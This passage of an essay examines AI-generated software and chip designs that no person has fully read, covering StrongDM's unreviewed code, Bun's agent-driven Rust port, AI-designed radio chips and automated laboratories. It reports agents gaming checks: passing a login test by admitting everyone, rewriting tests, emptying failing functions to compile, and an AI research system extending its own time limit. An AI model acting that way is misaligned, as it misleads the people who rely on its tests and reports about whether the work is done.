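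*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* also draws on interviews with 24 developers. They complained about the number, size and quality of pull requests, pressure to be productive, and authors who took too little responsibility for their submissions. Tired reviewers then read superficially or skipped the review. The researchers chose developers with heavy review loads, whose experience is probably worse than average. Some firms have gone further and stopped reading code altogether.

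Coding has sped up far more than the delivery of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Commits rose by a cumulative 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's article about the study, *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). In four large app marketplaces, the economists found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

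They explain the gap by the steps that people still carry out. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. That is low. As an illustration, suppose that output Y depends equally on coding, C, and on the human work of deciding, checking and releasing, H:

Y = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from an elasticity of 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25). If C rises from 1 to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption. A larger weight on coding would raise both figures, but human work would still limit the gain.

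When commits grow faster than releases, maintainers have more to understand in each release. If commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, a team that used to put 10 commits into a release would put in about 21. The gap also means that a firm's quickest way to gain more from AI is to shorten the human steps, and review is one of the easiest to shorten.

After a series of outages, Amazon reportedly began in March 2026 to require a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes by more junior colleagues. The rule does not by itself show that AI-written code caused the outages. It ensures that an experienced person has at least seen each change, which would help her take over the code if she had also studied it. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing a 1,000-line change takes five hours, and a senior engineer with a queue of such changes may be tempted to sign without reading them closely.

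### What developers report

Between May and September 2026, Tavantzis and colleagues collected developers' accounts of losing track of their own systems. Of the 76 sources they kept, 58 were articles by practitioners and 11 came from companies or vendors, some of which may sell a remedy for the problem they describe. The rest were five preprints, an industry report and a technical document.

The reviewers scored each source from 0 to 2 on five criteria, including evidence and objectivity, and kept those with at least 5 points out of 10. A source could therefore score 0 for evidence and still be included. The review lists problems that can occur, but the reviewers deliberately did not report how often each complaint appeared, because people who write blog posts about AI are not a representative sample of developers.

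In some of the accounts, engineers hesitate to change parts of a system they no longer trust, which fits one of the explanations Sawada and colleagues gave for why agents' files had few later changes. One writer contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Another describes how a small group ends up with the deep knowledge of a system and has to do all the difficult work. Newcomers also take longer to learn a system when none of their colleagues can explain why it works as it does.

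Some of the writers worry about losing access to AI tools. One remarks that developers used to need only a keyboard and a text editor for work that now requires a subscription to an AI supplier. Another warns of a "cognitive meltdown", in which a system becomes incomprehensible, but does not report having seen one.

The suggested remedies are mostly old habits applied more strictly. Developers should refuse to merge code they cannot explain, keep each change small enough to review in one sitting, and write down why they made it. One suggestion is to have the agent question the developer about the code it wrote and block the commit until she can answer. Tavantzis and colleagues call for trials of such practices in real workplaces, because the sources offer mainly experience and opinion.

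### Private systems and the measurement of understanding

The three repository studies cover only public projects, and none focuses on systems that many other activities depend on. Banks, hospitals and telephone companies keep most of their code private, and their records could differ from those of public projects in either direction. A bank may insist on careful human review because regulators and customers would punish a failure, but a company under a mandate to double its output may review less than a volunteer project. The studies also excluded agents' pull requests that projects rejected, so the code they followed had already passed whatever check a project applied.

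Even with complete access to private repositories, researchers could not tell how well people understand the code. A commit history records who changed a file and when, but not whether that person could have done it without help. Some practitioners suggest measuring how long a team takes to recover from failures, or how often its changes cause new ones. These figures may eventually reveal a lack of understanding, but they also depend on the quality of the team's tools. If an AI system makes the repairs, recovery times could stay short while the staff's knowledge disappeared.

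The practitioner review proposes a more direct check, a quarterly audit in which the team picks frequently changed files that AI wrote and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. If each engineer took half an hour per file, auditing 508 files, the number in the May study, would take 508 hours of staff time, or about three months of one person's work. Many firms could afford that, especially with a smaller sample. But an engineer may explain a file fluently and still be wrong, like the one in Ginac's payment example who relied on an outdated theory. A stricter audit would give each engineer a small change to make with the AI switched off, as Borg and colleagues did in their experiment, and then run the tests on the result.

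## Case reports of software that no person has read

StrongDM, a company that sells security software, has told its AI team not to review any code. An engineer cannot explain a file she has not studied. Most of what outsiders know about such projects comes from the people who run them or from guests they invited. These accounts are good evidence of how the teams work, but weaker evidence of how reliable the software is.

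### StrongDM's software factory

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, founded the team in July 2025 with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, gives its two rules, that people must not write code and must not review it. Earlier models had accumulated errors over a long run of changes until the program collapsed. In late 2024 he noticed that a new version of Claude 3.5 had begun to improve programs over such runs. In what StrongDM calls the team's factory, people decide what the software should do and which situations it has to handle. Agents then write the program, run it and revise it until it behaves as described.

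The first agents took shortcuts. If a test checks only that a permitted user can log in, an agent can pass it by writing a function that lets everybody in. Agents could also rewrite any test stored with the code to match whatever the code did. The team therefore began to write what it calls scenarios, each of which describes something a user wants to do from start to finish. The team often keeps them outside the codebase, away from the agents that build the program. A language model then judges whether the result would satisfy the user.

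Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, saw the system in October 2025 as an invited guest. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very good at finding faults. The team's imitation services impressed him most. StrongDM's software manages people's permissions in other companies' services, such as the login service Okta and the chat service Slack. Because the real services limit how many requests a tester can send, agents built working copies of six of them. In the copy of Slack, simulated new employees introduced themselves one after another, each about to need access to several systems. The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause on a live service.

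As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's complete public documentation and had it write a program that answered requests as the service would, with a simple user interface. Taylor later added that the agents aimed for full compatibility with the most popular client libraries, the code that programmers use to connect to the real service. Such a copy can still lack behaviour that neither the documentation nor the libraries cover, and someone has to update it whenever the real service changes.

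The team scores its software by "satisfaction":

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user / all runs

Suppose agents run 500 scenarios 20 times each, and 9,800 of the 10,000 runs satisfy the judge, giving a satisfaction score of 98%. The 200 failures might be spread evenly across the scenarios, which would be a nuisance, or they might come from ten scenarios that fail every time. If one of those ten tests whether a dismissed employee loses access, the software has a serious security hole despite the 98% score. The team could find the hole by looking at each scenario's results, but only if somebody had written that scenario.

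Neither McCarthy nor Willison reports how often the finished software fails, or how much of what StrongDM's customers use came from the factory. McCarthy's company benefits from the attention, and Willison saw demonstrations. Elsewhere Willison called the two rules "clear insanity" for a security company, but also a reason to watch it closely. He also worried about the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI use, which Willison put at about $20,000 per engineer per month.

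No one has read the team's code, but a person could probably understand it. One of the team's published programs, which stores agents' conversation histories, has about 32,200 lines in three common languages. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read it in about 160 hours. Another consists only of three detailed specification files, which users are meant to give to their own coding agent. A team that lost its AI supplier could give the same files to another supplier's model. If it lost access to all AI, it would have an unusually clear record of what the software is for, but no one who knew how the code worked. It would also lose the language model that decides whether each scenario has succeeded.

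### A kernel its engineers could not explain

The best-known story about incomprehensible AI code concerns a kernel, a small program that does one piece of a model's arithmetic on an AI chip. *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an interview with Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said that OpenAI engineers had scrolled through the code with him. According to Nanos, they knew the hardware and the general ideas well but had no idea what this kernel did. "You can go line by line and it's like nope, nope, nope," he said. He added that the AI understood and tested the code, and that its kernels were correct and performed very well. He thinks people don't necessarily have to reason deeply about such code, because the AI knows how to move data around the chip.

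This is a magazine's report of what a visitor said other people understood. Nanos inferred it from how the engineers reacted while scrolling, and the article does not include their own account. They may also have been the wrong people to ask. The kernel was for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses a technique called multi-head latent attention. According to MindStudio, a seller of AI tools that retells the story, OpenAI does not use the technique in its own models, so it had no such kernel and had its coding agent, Codex, write one.

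Tangermann calls it a GPU kernel, but MindStudio says the kernel ran on Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip. That is plausible, because SemiAnalysis reports testing Jalapeño in the laboratory with OpenAI engineers. The difference matters for repair because many specialists outside OpenAI can write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, but few are likely to know Jalapeño well enough to fix a kernel written for it.

MindStudio describes some of the kernels as about 3,000 lines long and close to the chip's own instructions. Reading one at 200 lines an hour would take 15 hours, though code this dense would take far longer. A specialist with a few weeks, the chip's manual and the published description of DeepSeek's technique might well work it out. The story shows at most that the engineers present had not understood the kernel, and nobody has reported a serious attempt that failed.

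In *The Kernel I Wrote Without Knowing CUDA*, tgmerritt describes a smaller case, submitting an AI-written GPU kernel to FlashInfer, an open-source library that popular programs for running language models use. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its chips. tgmerritt has 25 years' experience in technology but had never written a kernel, and could not explain what this one's key instructions do inside the chip. The kernel passed all six correctness tests, which compared its results with those of a version using more precise numbers. Because the library is public, its maintainers can read the kernel and refuse it. They could perhaps also repair it without AI, which tgmerritt could not do.

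### The port of Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running, bundling, installing and testing JavaScript programs. Users download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the fullest account of any of these cases. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model for much of the port.

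Bun kept having memory faults, such as using memory after the program had released it. In Zig, programmers must write most of the code that releases memory. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. Sumner estimated that porting Bun's 535,496 lines by hand would take three engineers familiar with the code about a year, so the team would never have done it.

Sumner supervised the agents alone, using about 50 automated workflows over 11 days.

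1. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the result down as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of stored data had to last, and recorded that in a table.
2. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections.
3. Up to 64 agents did the same for the rest. At its peak, the group wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and none of the code worked yet.
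4. Agents fixed about 16,000 errors reported by the compiler.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests and corrected the program until all of them passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

When something went wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions and let them fix the code. At one point the agents got the program to compile by emptying the functions that contained errors. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and a few hours later the problem stopped. AI use up to the merge cost about $165,000 at list prices.

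Sumner read a lot of the code himself, comparing the two versions side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences. But he cannot have read most of the 1,009,272 lines the port added. A person reading 200 lines an hour, day and night for 11 days, would cover about 5% of them.

He lists 19 known regressions, faults that the port introduced, and says the team has fixed them all. Two of them differ in how easily a reader could have caught them. In Zig, a check called "assert" is an ordinary function, so any code inside its brackets always runs. Rust's nearest equivalent is removed from the version that users receive, along with everything inside the brackets. One of these checks also added a file to a list, and without that step live updating of web pages broke in some projects. The Zig and Rust lines look nearly identical, so only a reader who knew both languages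 well would have noticed the fault. In the other case, an agent had used 64 as a temporary value and nobody replaced it, though a comment next to it said it was temporary, so anyone who read the comment could have caught the mistake. It cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

### Bun since the port

Claude Code switched to the Rust version in a release on 17 June. Sumner says that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. The database company Prisma says it has run the Rust version in production. Under the old version, its applications could wake from a pause and wait forever for database connections that no longer existed. A Prisma engineer told Sumner that the Rust version handled the same failures perfectly.

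The first stable release, Bun 1.4, followed on 20 August. According to Bun (2026), it fixed more than 2,900 issues, counting everything since version 1.3.0, and another release two weeks later fixed 202 more. Willison (2026) noticed that the 1.4 release notes played down the port. Neither count separates faults in the port from old faults and feature requests, so they are of little use in judging whether the port made Bun more reliable. Sumner's own count in July is more useful because it covers only bugs that were present in the last Zig version and gone from the Rust one, and it found 128.

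Sumner reports that the new code feels very similar to the old, and that anyone who understood the Zig will understand the Rust. He wanted the team to be able to maintain the result, so the agents kept the old structure and translated it almost line by line. The team will reorganise it gradually. The translation preserves much of what Naur meant by a program theory, because an engineer who knew why a part of the Zig program existed can find its counterpart and still knows the reason.

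The Bun team could therefore probably repair the port without AI, as long as its members know Rust. Although largely unread, Bun is easier to understand than its size suggests. This advantage may shrink as the code changes. Andrew Kelley, Zig's creator, says that RoboBun, the project's automated account, has become its largest contributor. Bun also runs automatic tools that continuously feed random input to its parsers and pass any bugs they find to Claude to fix, although people review the fixes.

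Critics doubt that the port is finished. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a discussion on a Zig forum, one commenter argues that a traditional rewrite would have produced code in Rust's normal style. In the commenter's view, Bun has paid about $160,000 to add to its technical debt and will have to pay again to remove it. About 4% of the Rust code is still in sections where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's safety checks, and Sumner expects that share to fall.

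### curl and its copies

The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, still have an understanding of its code that can be lost when software is ported to another language. In November 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, on agents that had converted its 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in just over three weeks. During that time, curl's team merged more than 300 commits, including about 200 bug fixes and a few security fixes, and none of the Rust copies includes them. Stenberg expected another 200 fixes in the following month and asked whether the copies would keep up.

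Stenberg has a stake in the original, and one possible answer to his question is that agents could translate each new fix as it appears, much as they translated the program. But the copies would still depend on curl's maintainers to find what needs fixing. Bun avoided this problem because its team moved to the new version and stopped developing the old one. If AI disappeared, curl's maintainers could probably go on repairing the C version, as they did for decades before coding agents existed. A person who had only asked an agent for a Rust copy would have to learn 340,000 lines of code, which would take about 1,700 hours to read.

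### Whether tests can replace reading

Defenders of unread code point out that programmers already depend on the machine instructions a compiler produces, which hardly any of them read. Kemerer and Paulk also found that human review misses many defects. Bun's tests make more than a million checks on some platforms, and they run every time.

AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port, arguing that Sumner didn't simply ask a model for a rewrite but followed a careful procedure with a trial run, hostile reviewers and the full test suite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* is more cautious, attributing the result to a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely strong test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on AI. So even the leading example of testing code instead of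 reading it depended on a person who understood the program.

The comparison with compilers is also imperfect. A compiler translates a precise text, which people can repair when the program misbehaves. A specification in ordinary language leaves much unsaid, and two agents given the same one will write different programs.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why Bun had so many bugs in Zig if its test suite could catch everything. If the tests missed those bugs, they could miss new ones in a million unreviewed lines. He also thinks projects get rid of bugs mainly by putting engineers to work on them. Kelley is not a neutral critic, since he had fallen out with Sumner and many people saw the port as a judgment on his language, but his argument does not depend on his motives.

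This objection is strongest against the claim that the tests make Bun safe. Sumner needed to show only that the new program was at least as good as the old one. Passing the same tests is decent evidence for that, and Rust's compiler added a check that the Zig version never had. The 19 regressions show that the evidence was incomplete. Patel and colleagues found the same weakness in much smaller pieces of code written by agents.

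Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a different problem with StrongDM's method. Testing works partly because the tester thinks differently from the builder, and that difference shrinks when the same model does both jobs. Agents also aim for a good score on the test, which is not the same as meeting the user's needs. The effect on StrongDM's measure is easy to work out. If a share f of all runs really fail, and the judge overlooks a share m of those failures but never rejects a good run, then

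reported satisfaction = 1 − f × (1 − m)

When 4% of runs fail and the judge catches all of them, satisfaction is 96%. If the judge tends to miss the same errors as the builder and overlooks three quarters of the failures, satisfaction rises to 99%, so a less accurate judge can raise the score. Using a different supplier's model as the judge would help, as would having people check a sample of its verdicts. Hiding the scenarios also helps, but less once agents have revised the program many times in response to the same scenarios.

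Testing can replace the most code reading when an independent source supplies the right answers. A kernel can be checked against a slower, more precise version, and Bun could be checked against its old tests. New software has no earlier version to compare with. Security software is even harder to test, because much of its job is to refuse requests that nobody foresaw. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, can cover every input, but only for requirements that people have stated exactly. The case for leaving code unread is therefore weakest for StrongDM's security software.

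Stanford Law School's article also argues that existing regulation is not ready for a company that has given up review, because review is one way people take responsibility for what software does. If StrongDM's software let in an intruder, the company could show that the software had passed its scenarios, but no engineer could say she had checked the code.

Tests help less with repair than with auditing. Bun's tests are ordinary programs, so engineers could still run them if every AI model were unavailable. A failed test would show that something was wrong, but the engineers would still have to find the fault in the code. Sumner's team could start from the Zig program they remembered, but a StrongDM engineer would be reading the code for the first time.

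## Case reports from chip design, laboratories and logistics

Some radio chip designers can see every piece of metal in a computer-generated layout and measure what it does, but cannot say why it works. These chips are probably the best-documented candidates for systems that people cannot understand. By contrast, an engineer who has never seen a StrongDM program can still open the code and read it.

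### Designing a radio chip backwards

Phones, car radars and satellites contain chips that send and receive radio signals. Besides transistors, these chips have metal structures that steer the signal, for example by blocking unwanted frequencies or passing power from an amplifier to an antenna with little loss. Engineers usually design these structures by starting from a known shape, then repeatedly simulating and adjusting it. Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, called such chips "fundamentally handcrafted" in Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*.

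In December 2024 Sengupta's group and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published an inverse design method in *Nature Communications*. The method starts from the behaviour engineers want and searches for a shape that produces it. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes the steps, as does *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?*, a blog post by MathWorks, whose software the team used.

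1. The engineers specify the target. For each frequency, they state how much of a signal entering at one connection point, or port, should leave at each of the others and how much should bounce back.
2. They divide the chip area into a grid of squares, each either metal or empty. The grids had between 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares and covered areas 0.2 to 0.5 mm wide.
3. A conventional simulator calculates the behaviour of many such patterns. A neural network trains on the results until it can predict what a new pattern will do from its picture.
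4. A search program generates 4,000 random patterns, and the network predicts the behaviour of each. The program keeps the patterns closest to the target, changes them at random to make another 4,000, and repeats the process.
5. A commercial factory makes the chips, and the team measures them.

Engineers also run a final check on the most promising layouts before manufacture, according to Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss*.

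The search would be impractical without the neural network. A 10 × 10 grid allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, and a 25 × 25 grid allows about 10¹⁸⁸. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) applies a similar method to a 15 × 15 grid. Its network, trained on about 75,000 simulated circuits, makes each prediction in less than a millisecond, so a round of 4,000 candidates takes under four seconds. The same round would take nearly three days if each full simulation took one minute.

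The Princeton chips performed about as well as the network had predicted. Designing a structure 0.3 mm wide took about six minutes, against 21 days by traditional methods, not counting the time spent simulating the training examples and training the network. The group's earlier paper, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), gives measurements for an amplifier with an output structure designed this way. The amplifier worked from 30 to 94 GHz, delivered between 47 and 89 milliwatts, and turned 16% to 24.7% of its supply power into added signal power.

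"Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said of the 2024 layouts. He also said that human designers still needed to correct the method's pitfalls. Many of the designs did not work at all, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*. *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design* (James, 2025) reports that engineers set the objectives, interpret the results and refine the final designs. They also decide how the transistors and metal structures connect, so the part that nobody can explain is a small piece of metal inside a circuit that people planned.

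### Whether anyone could explain the layouts

Programs that don't use neural networks can also produce layouts this strange. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes one by Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. The program starts from an ordinary shape such as a spiral and adds or removes a bit of metal at random, in up to seven layers. It simulates each change in full and keeps only those that improve the circuit. Tower Semiconductor, a commercial manufacturer, has made the chips. Chenna says his team can't explain why the shapes work, and Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, says he can't explain why they outperform his own.

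Both say this is the case for now, which leaves open whether the layouts are incomprehensible or only unexplained. The simulator uses the standard equations of electromagnetism, so the physics is not in doubt. In Naur's terms, engineers have no theory of the layout, because they lack a shorter account that would let them predict the effect of a change without simulating it.

One way to form a theory of how a device works is to measure it in operation. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) moved a glass probe over a filter that their software had designed on a 13 × 13 grid, and mapped the electric field above it. The filter passes signals up to 7 GHz and blocks more than 99% of the power above 9.5 GHz. At the frequencies it passes, the field followed a continuous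 path of metal from input to output. Near the cut-off, the field formed standing waves, rather like those in a conventional filter made of parallel lines. The researchers wrote that the filter's behaviour only "somewhat" corresponds to that of conventional filters, and they presented parts of their explanation as likely, not proven.

Sengupta has since tried asking a language model. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 layouts as grids of text characters, without a calculator or simulator, and asked it to redraw each one as an ordinary circuit of capacitors, inductors and lines. It traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, except that it missed one isolated square. Its predictions of how the circuits would behave were less accurate. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the largest possible error, its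 average error on eight computer-designed layouts was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for a fixed guess. It tended to place features at frequencies about 16% too low, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five layouts designed for 40 GHz.

The model then had to repair seven designs that had missed their specifications. It could change at most 12 of the 324 squares and receive five simulation results per design. All seven designs improved, and five met their specifications. In one case, the model identified a metal block connected only to ground and changed two squares to connect it to the signal path. It predicted that the loss would fall from about 17% of signal power to 9%, and the simulated loss was 10%.

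Zhou and Sengupta did not compare the model with a program that tries small random changes using the same number of simulations, so some of the repairs may have needed little understanding. They ran each repair once and manufactured none of the results. The redrawn circuits are more useful than the repairs to engineers taking over a design, because an engineer can run one in an ordinary circuit simulator and check whether it behaves like the layout. A firm that lost its AI would still have any circuits it had already collected and checked.

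These two studies suggest that people could largely understand small, single-layer layouts if they studied them. Neither study covered layouts with several metal layers, like Chenna's. Designers can also ask for layouts that are easier to follow. Electronics For You reports that the Princeton software has one mode for maximum performance and another for layouts that resemble traditional ones and are easier to analyse and debug. Software at the University of Waterloo, described in *Automated design framework delivers a GaN power amplifier linearized over 1 GHz* (2026), evolves the circuit as a network of connected parts before turning it into metal, so its designers presumably have a diagram of the result.

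### A circuit that worked in one place

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a search program to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a user can reconnect by loading a new configuration. Thompson allowed it 100 cells and no clock, the regular pulse that digital circuits normally use to keep time. The program tested every candidate configuration on the real chip and scored the output. After about 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the circuit did the task almost perfectly.

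Thompson then held cells at a fixed value one at a time to find out which ones mattered. A few had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed them. They may have affected it through the power supply or through electrical coupling with their neighbours. When he loaded the same configuration into another part of the chip, it performed less well until the program had evolved it further. The circuit was also reliable only within the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. In a later analysis, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell explained much, but not all, of how it worked.

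The Princeton search scored candidates in a simulator, never on a physical chip, so it could not exploit the quirks of one specimen. The simulator assumed the factory's normal materials, so a layout that works in it should work on every chip from that process. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* similarly says that other inverse-designed devices keep performing well despite small variations in manufacturing. A layout can thus be hard to explain but easy to reproduce. Thompson's circuit was hard to explain and to reproduce, and like Fogbank, it depended on something nobody had specified.

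### Replacing and measuring chips

Owners have to replace a faulty chip because they cannot change its circuits. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions. The designers had accidentally left some entries out of a table inside the chip. Intel could not correct the chips it had sold, so it offered to replace them and took a charge of $475 million. Nicely found the fault from the chip's results, without knowing how the circuit worked.

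If AI were withdrawn, a factory could go on making an AI-designed chip for years, because it would still have the design files. But the layout suits only one factory's metal and one set of frequencies, so engineers would need a new one if, for instance, the factory retired its process or a regulator moved the radio band. They could return to textbook shapes, which would probably perform less well and take longer to design. Gruet puts the conventional design cycle at six months to a year, compared with days or two weeks using Chenna's program.

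They could do this only if some of them still knew how. ZME Science warned that reliance on AI could erode designers' skills and leave a gap if the technology failed or became unavailable, which is Bainbridge's concern applied to chips. Hashemi expects the field to eventually need far fewer designers. Sengupta, quoted in Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, compared a newer version of his system to a vending machine. Engineers who can get a layout that easily have little reason to practise drawing one.

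These metal structures are easier to audit than to maintain. They are linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, so an engineer who measures a structure's response at each frequency can calculate its response to any mixture of them. A structure with two ports requires four measurements at each frequency, or 400 for 100 frequencies, which an instrument can take in a few minutes. These measurements do not show how the structure will age or whether it disturbs its neighbours, but they cover most of what its user needs to know.

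Measurement can cover only a small part of a digital chip's behaviour. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Testing a billion of them every second would take about 585 years, and an adder is one of the simplest parts of a processor. Imaging a chip from outside also leaves gaps. Hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang uses infrared imaging to check that chips contain what their makers say (bunnie studios, 2026). At 22 nanometres, the images can narrow down how many bits a block of memory could hold, but they cannot show individual bits. Huang notes that a designer could add a few kilobytes of hidden memory to a chip the size of the Baochip-1x without changing the chip's size.

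### Digital chips that AI systems design

Engineers describe a digital chip in a language such as Verilog, which looks much like program code. Software then turns the description into logic gates and decides where each one goes. People have not placed every gate of a large chip by hand for decades. The Component Club's *AI Designs Chip And It Works, But Should We Use It?* (2025) says that today's electronics often resemble black boxes that work until they fail, leaving even experienced engineers unsure why. People maintain and audit such a chip mainly through its Verilog, so it matters most whether AI leaves them Verilog they can read.

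In 2023, GPT-4 wrote the Verilog code for a small chip called QTcore-C1 in conversation with researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose changes to code and automatically scores the results, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google adopted the change for a coming version of its AI chip after checking that the circuit still gave correct results. AlphaEvolve wrote the change in Verilog, so the chip's engineers could review it as they would a colleague's suggestion.

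Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built software that designed a processor of about four million gates in five hours, using only examples of inputs and correct outputs, with no Verilog from human engineers. The team had the chip manufactured and ran Linux on it at roughly the speed of an Intel 486 processor from the early 1990s. In 2025 the same group described a successor that it said performed comparably to Arm's Cortex-A53, a widely used processor core from 2012. An engineer who inherited such a design would have the gates and the manual for the processor's instructions, but no designer's explanation of any part.

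In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent system had turned a 219-word description into the full layout of a processor in 12 hours. The company gave a clock speed of about 1.5 GHz, but the processor existed only in simulation. Like the Chinese processor, it follows RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions, so both teams can run the same program on their design and on an established RISC-V simulator and compare every step.

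Engineers can also ask for a design in stages that a program can compare. An agent first writes a plain mathematical model of the task, then a version with the limited precision and timing of real hardware, and finally the circuit description. If a fault first appears at the last stage, engineers know where to start looking, and anyone who takes over the chip can use the simpler versions as a guide. AI that only arranges parts poses less of a problem. VeoPlace, described in the Kempner Institute's *Rethinking Chip Design with AI That Can “See”*, uses a model that works with images and text to suggest where to place a chip's blocks. The arrangement affects speed and power use, but the chip is still meant to do what its Verilog describes.

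The digital cases are mostly announcements by the organisations that built the systems, and none describes engineers repairing the result without AI. They do show that chip firms have a strong reason to check their designs, because a firm that finds a mistake after manufacture has to make the chip again, while a software company can correct one quickly.

### Research that AI systems run

Unlike with a payment network, people can usually stop using a laboratory's results while they check them. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California is one of the best-known AI-run laboratories. Models choose a recipe for a material, robots mix and heat the powders, and another model analyzes the product's X-ray pattern to determine whether the recipe worked. If it did not, the system tries another. In November 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds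 in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

Outside chemists, including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton, examined the published X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements share positions at random. The software had misidentified these as new compounds with every atom in a fixed place. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the project as a demonstration that a laboratory could run on its own.

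People could audit the A-Lab's pipeline, and they found a serious fault. They needed the raw data, which the team had published, and years of experience reading X-ray patterns, which the team's software was meant to replace. Rerunning the work would be easier, because a recipe lists powders, temperatures and times, and a chemist with an ordinary furnace can follow it. Without the AI, the laboratory would be slower, and its staff would have to choose the recipes themselves.

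The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024, carries out machine learning research entirely by computer. It proposes an idea, changes a human-written program, runs the experiment and writes a paper, all for less than $15. Sakana reported that when an experiment took too long, the system sometimes edited the program to give itself more time, although its makers had wanted it to make the program faster.

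Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the system independently in 2025. Coding errors stopped 5 of its 12 experiments, and several others gave flawed or misleading results. One manuscript still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The researchers found these problems by reading what the system left behind. Researchers can also rerun the saved experiments on another computer without a language model, which is easier than buying and heating chemicals to repeat an A-Lab experiment. A machine-made proof can be even easier to check if another program can verify each step.

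Both pipelines failed mainly at evaluating their own results, and people could still follow what they had done. Withdrawing a result would do more harm if other systems had relied on it before anyone checked it, and this becomes more likely as output grows. A scientist might need an afternoon to read the code for one experiment, which is manageable for one paper but not for a pipeline that produces 50 a day.

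### Airlines, ports and data centres

Logistics firms have long relied on optimisation software, which searches for the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of rules. Southwest Airlines used a program called SkySolver to match crews to flights. When a severe winter storm reached the United States on 21 December 2022, cancellations left many of the airline's crew members in the wrong cities. Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, told staff that the software could not handle so many changes. Schedulers had to assign crews by hand, while crew members waited on the phone to report where they were.

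Watterson said the schedulers repeatedly came close to a complete plan before further disruption undid their work. The airline cut its schedule to about a third for several days and returned to normal on 30 December. The US Department of Transportation counted 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers, and later imposed a $140 million penalty.

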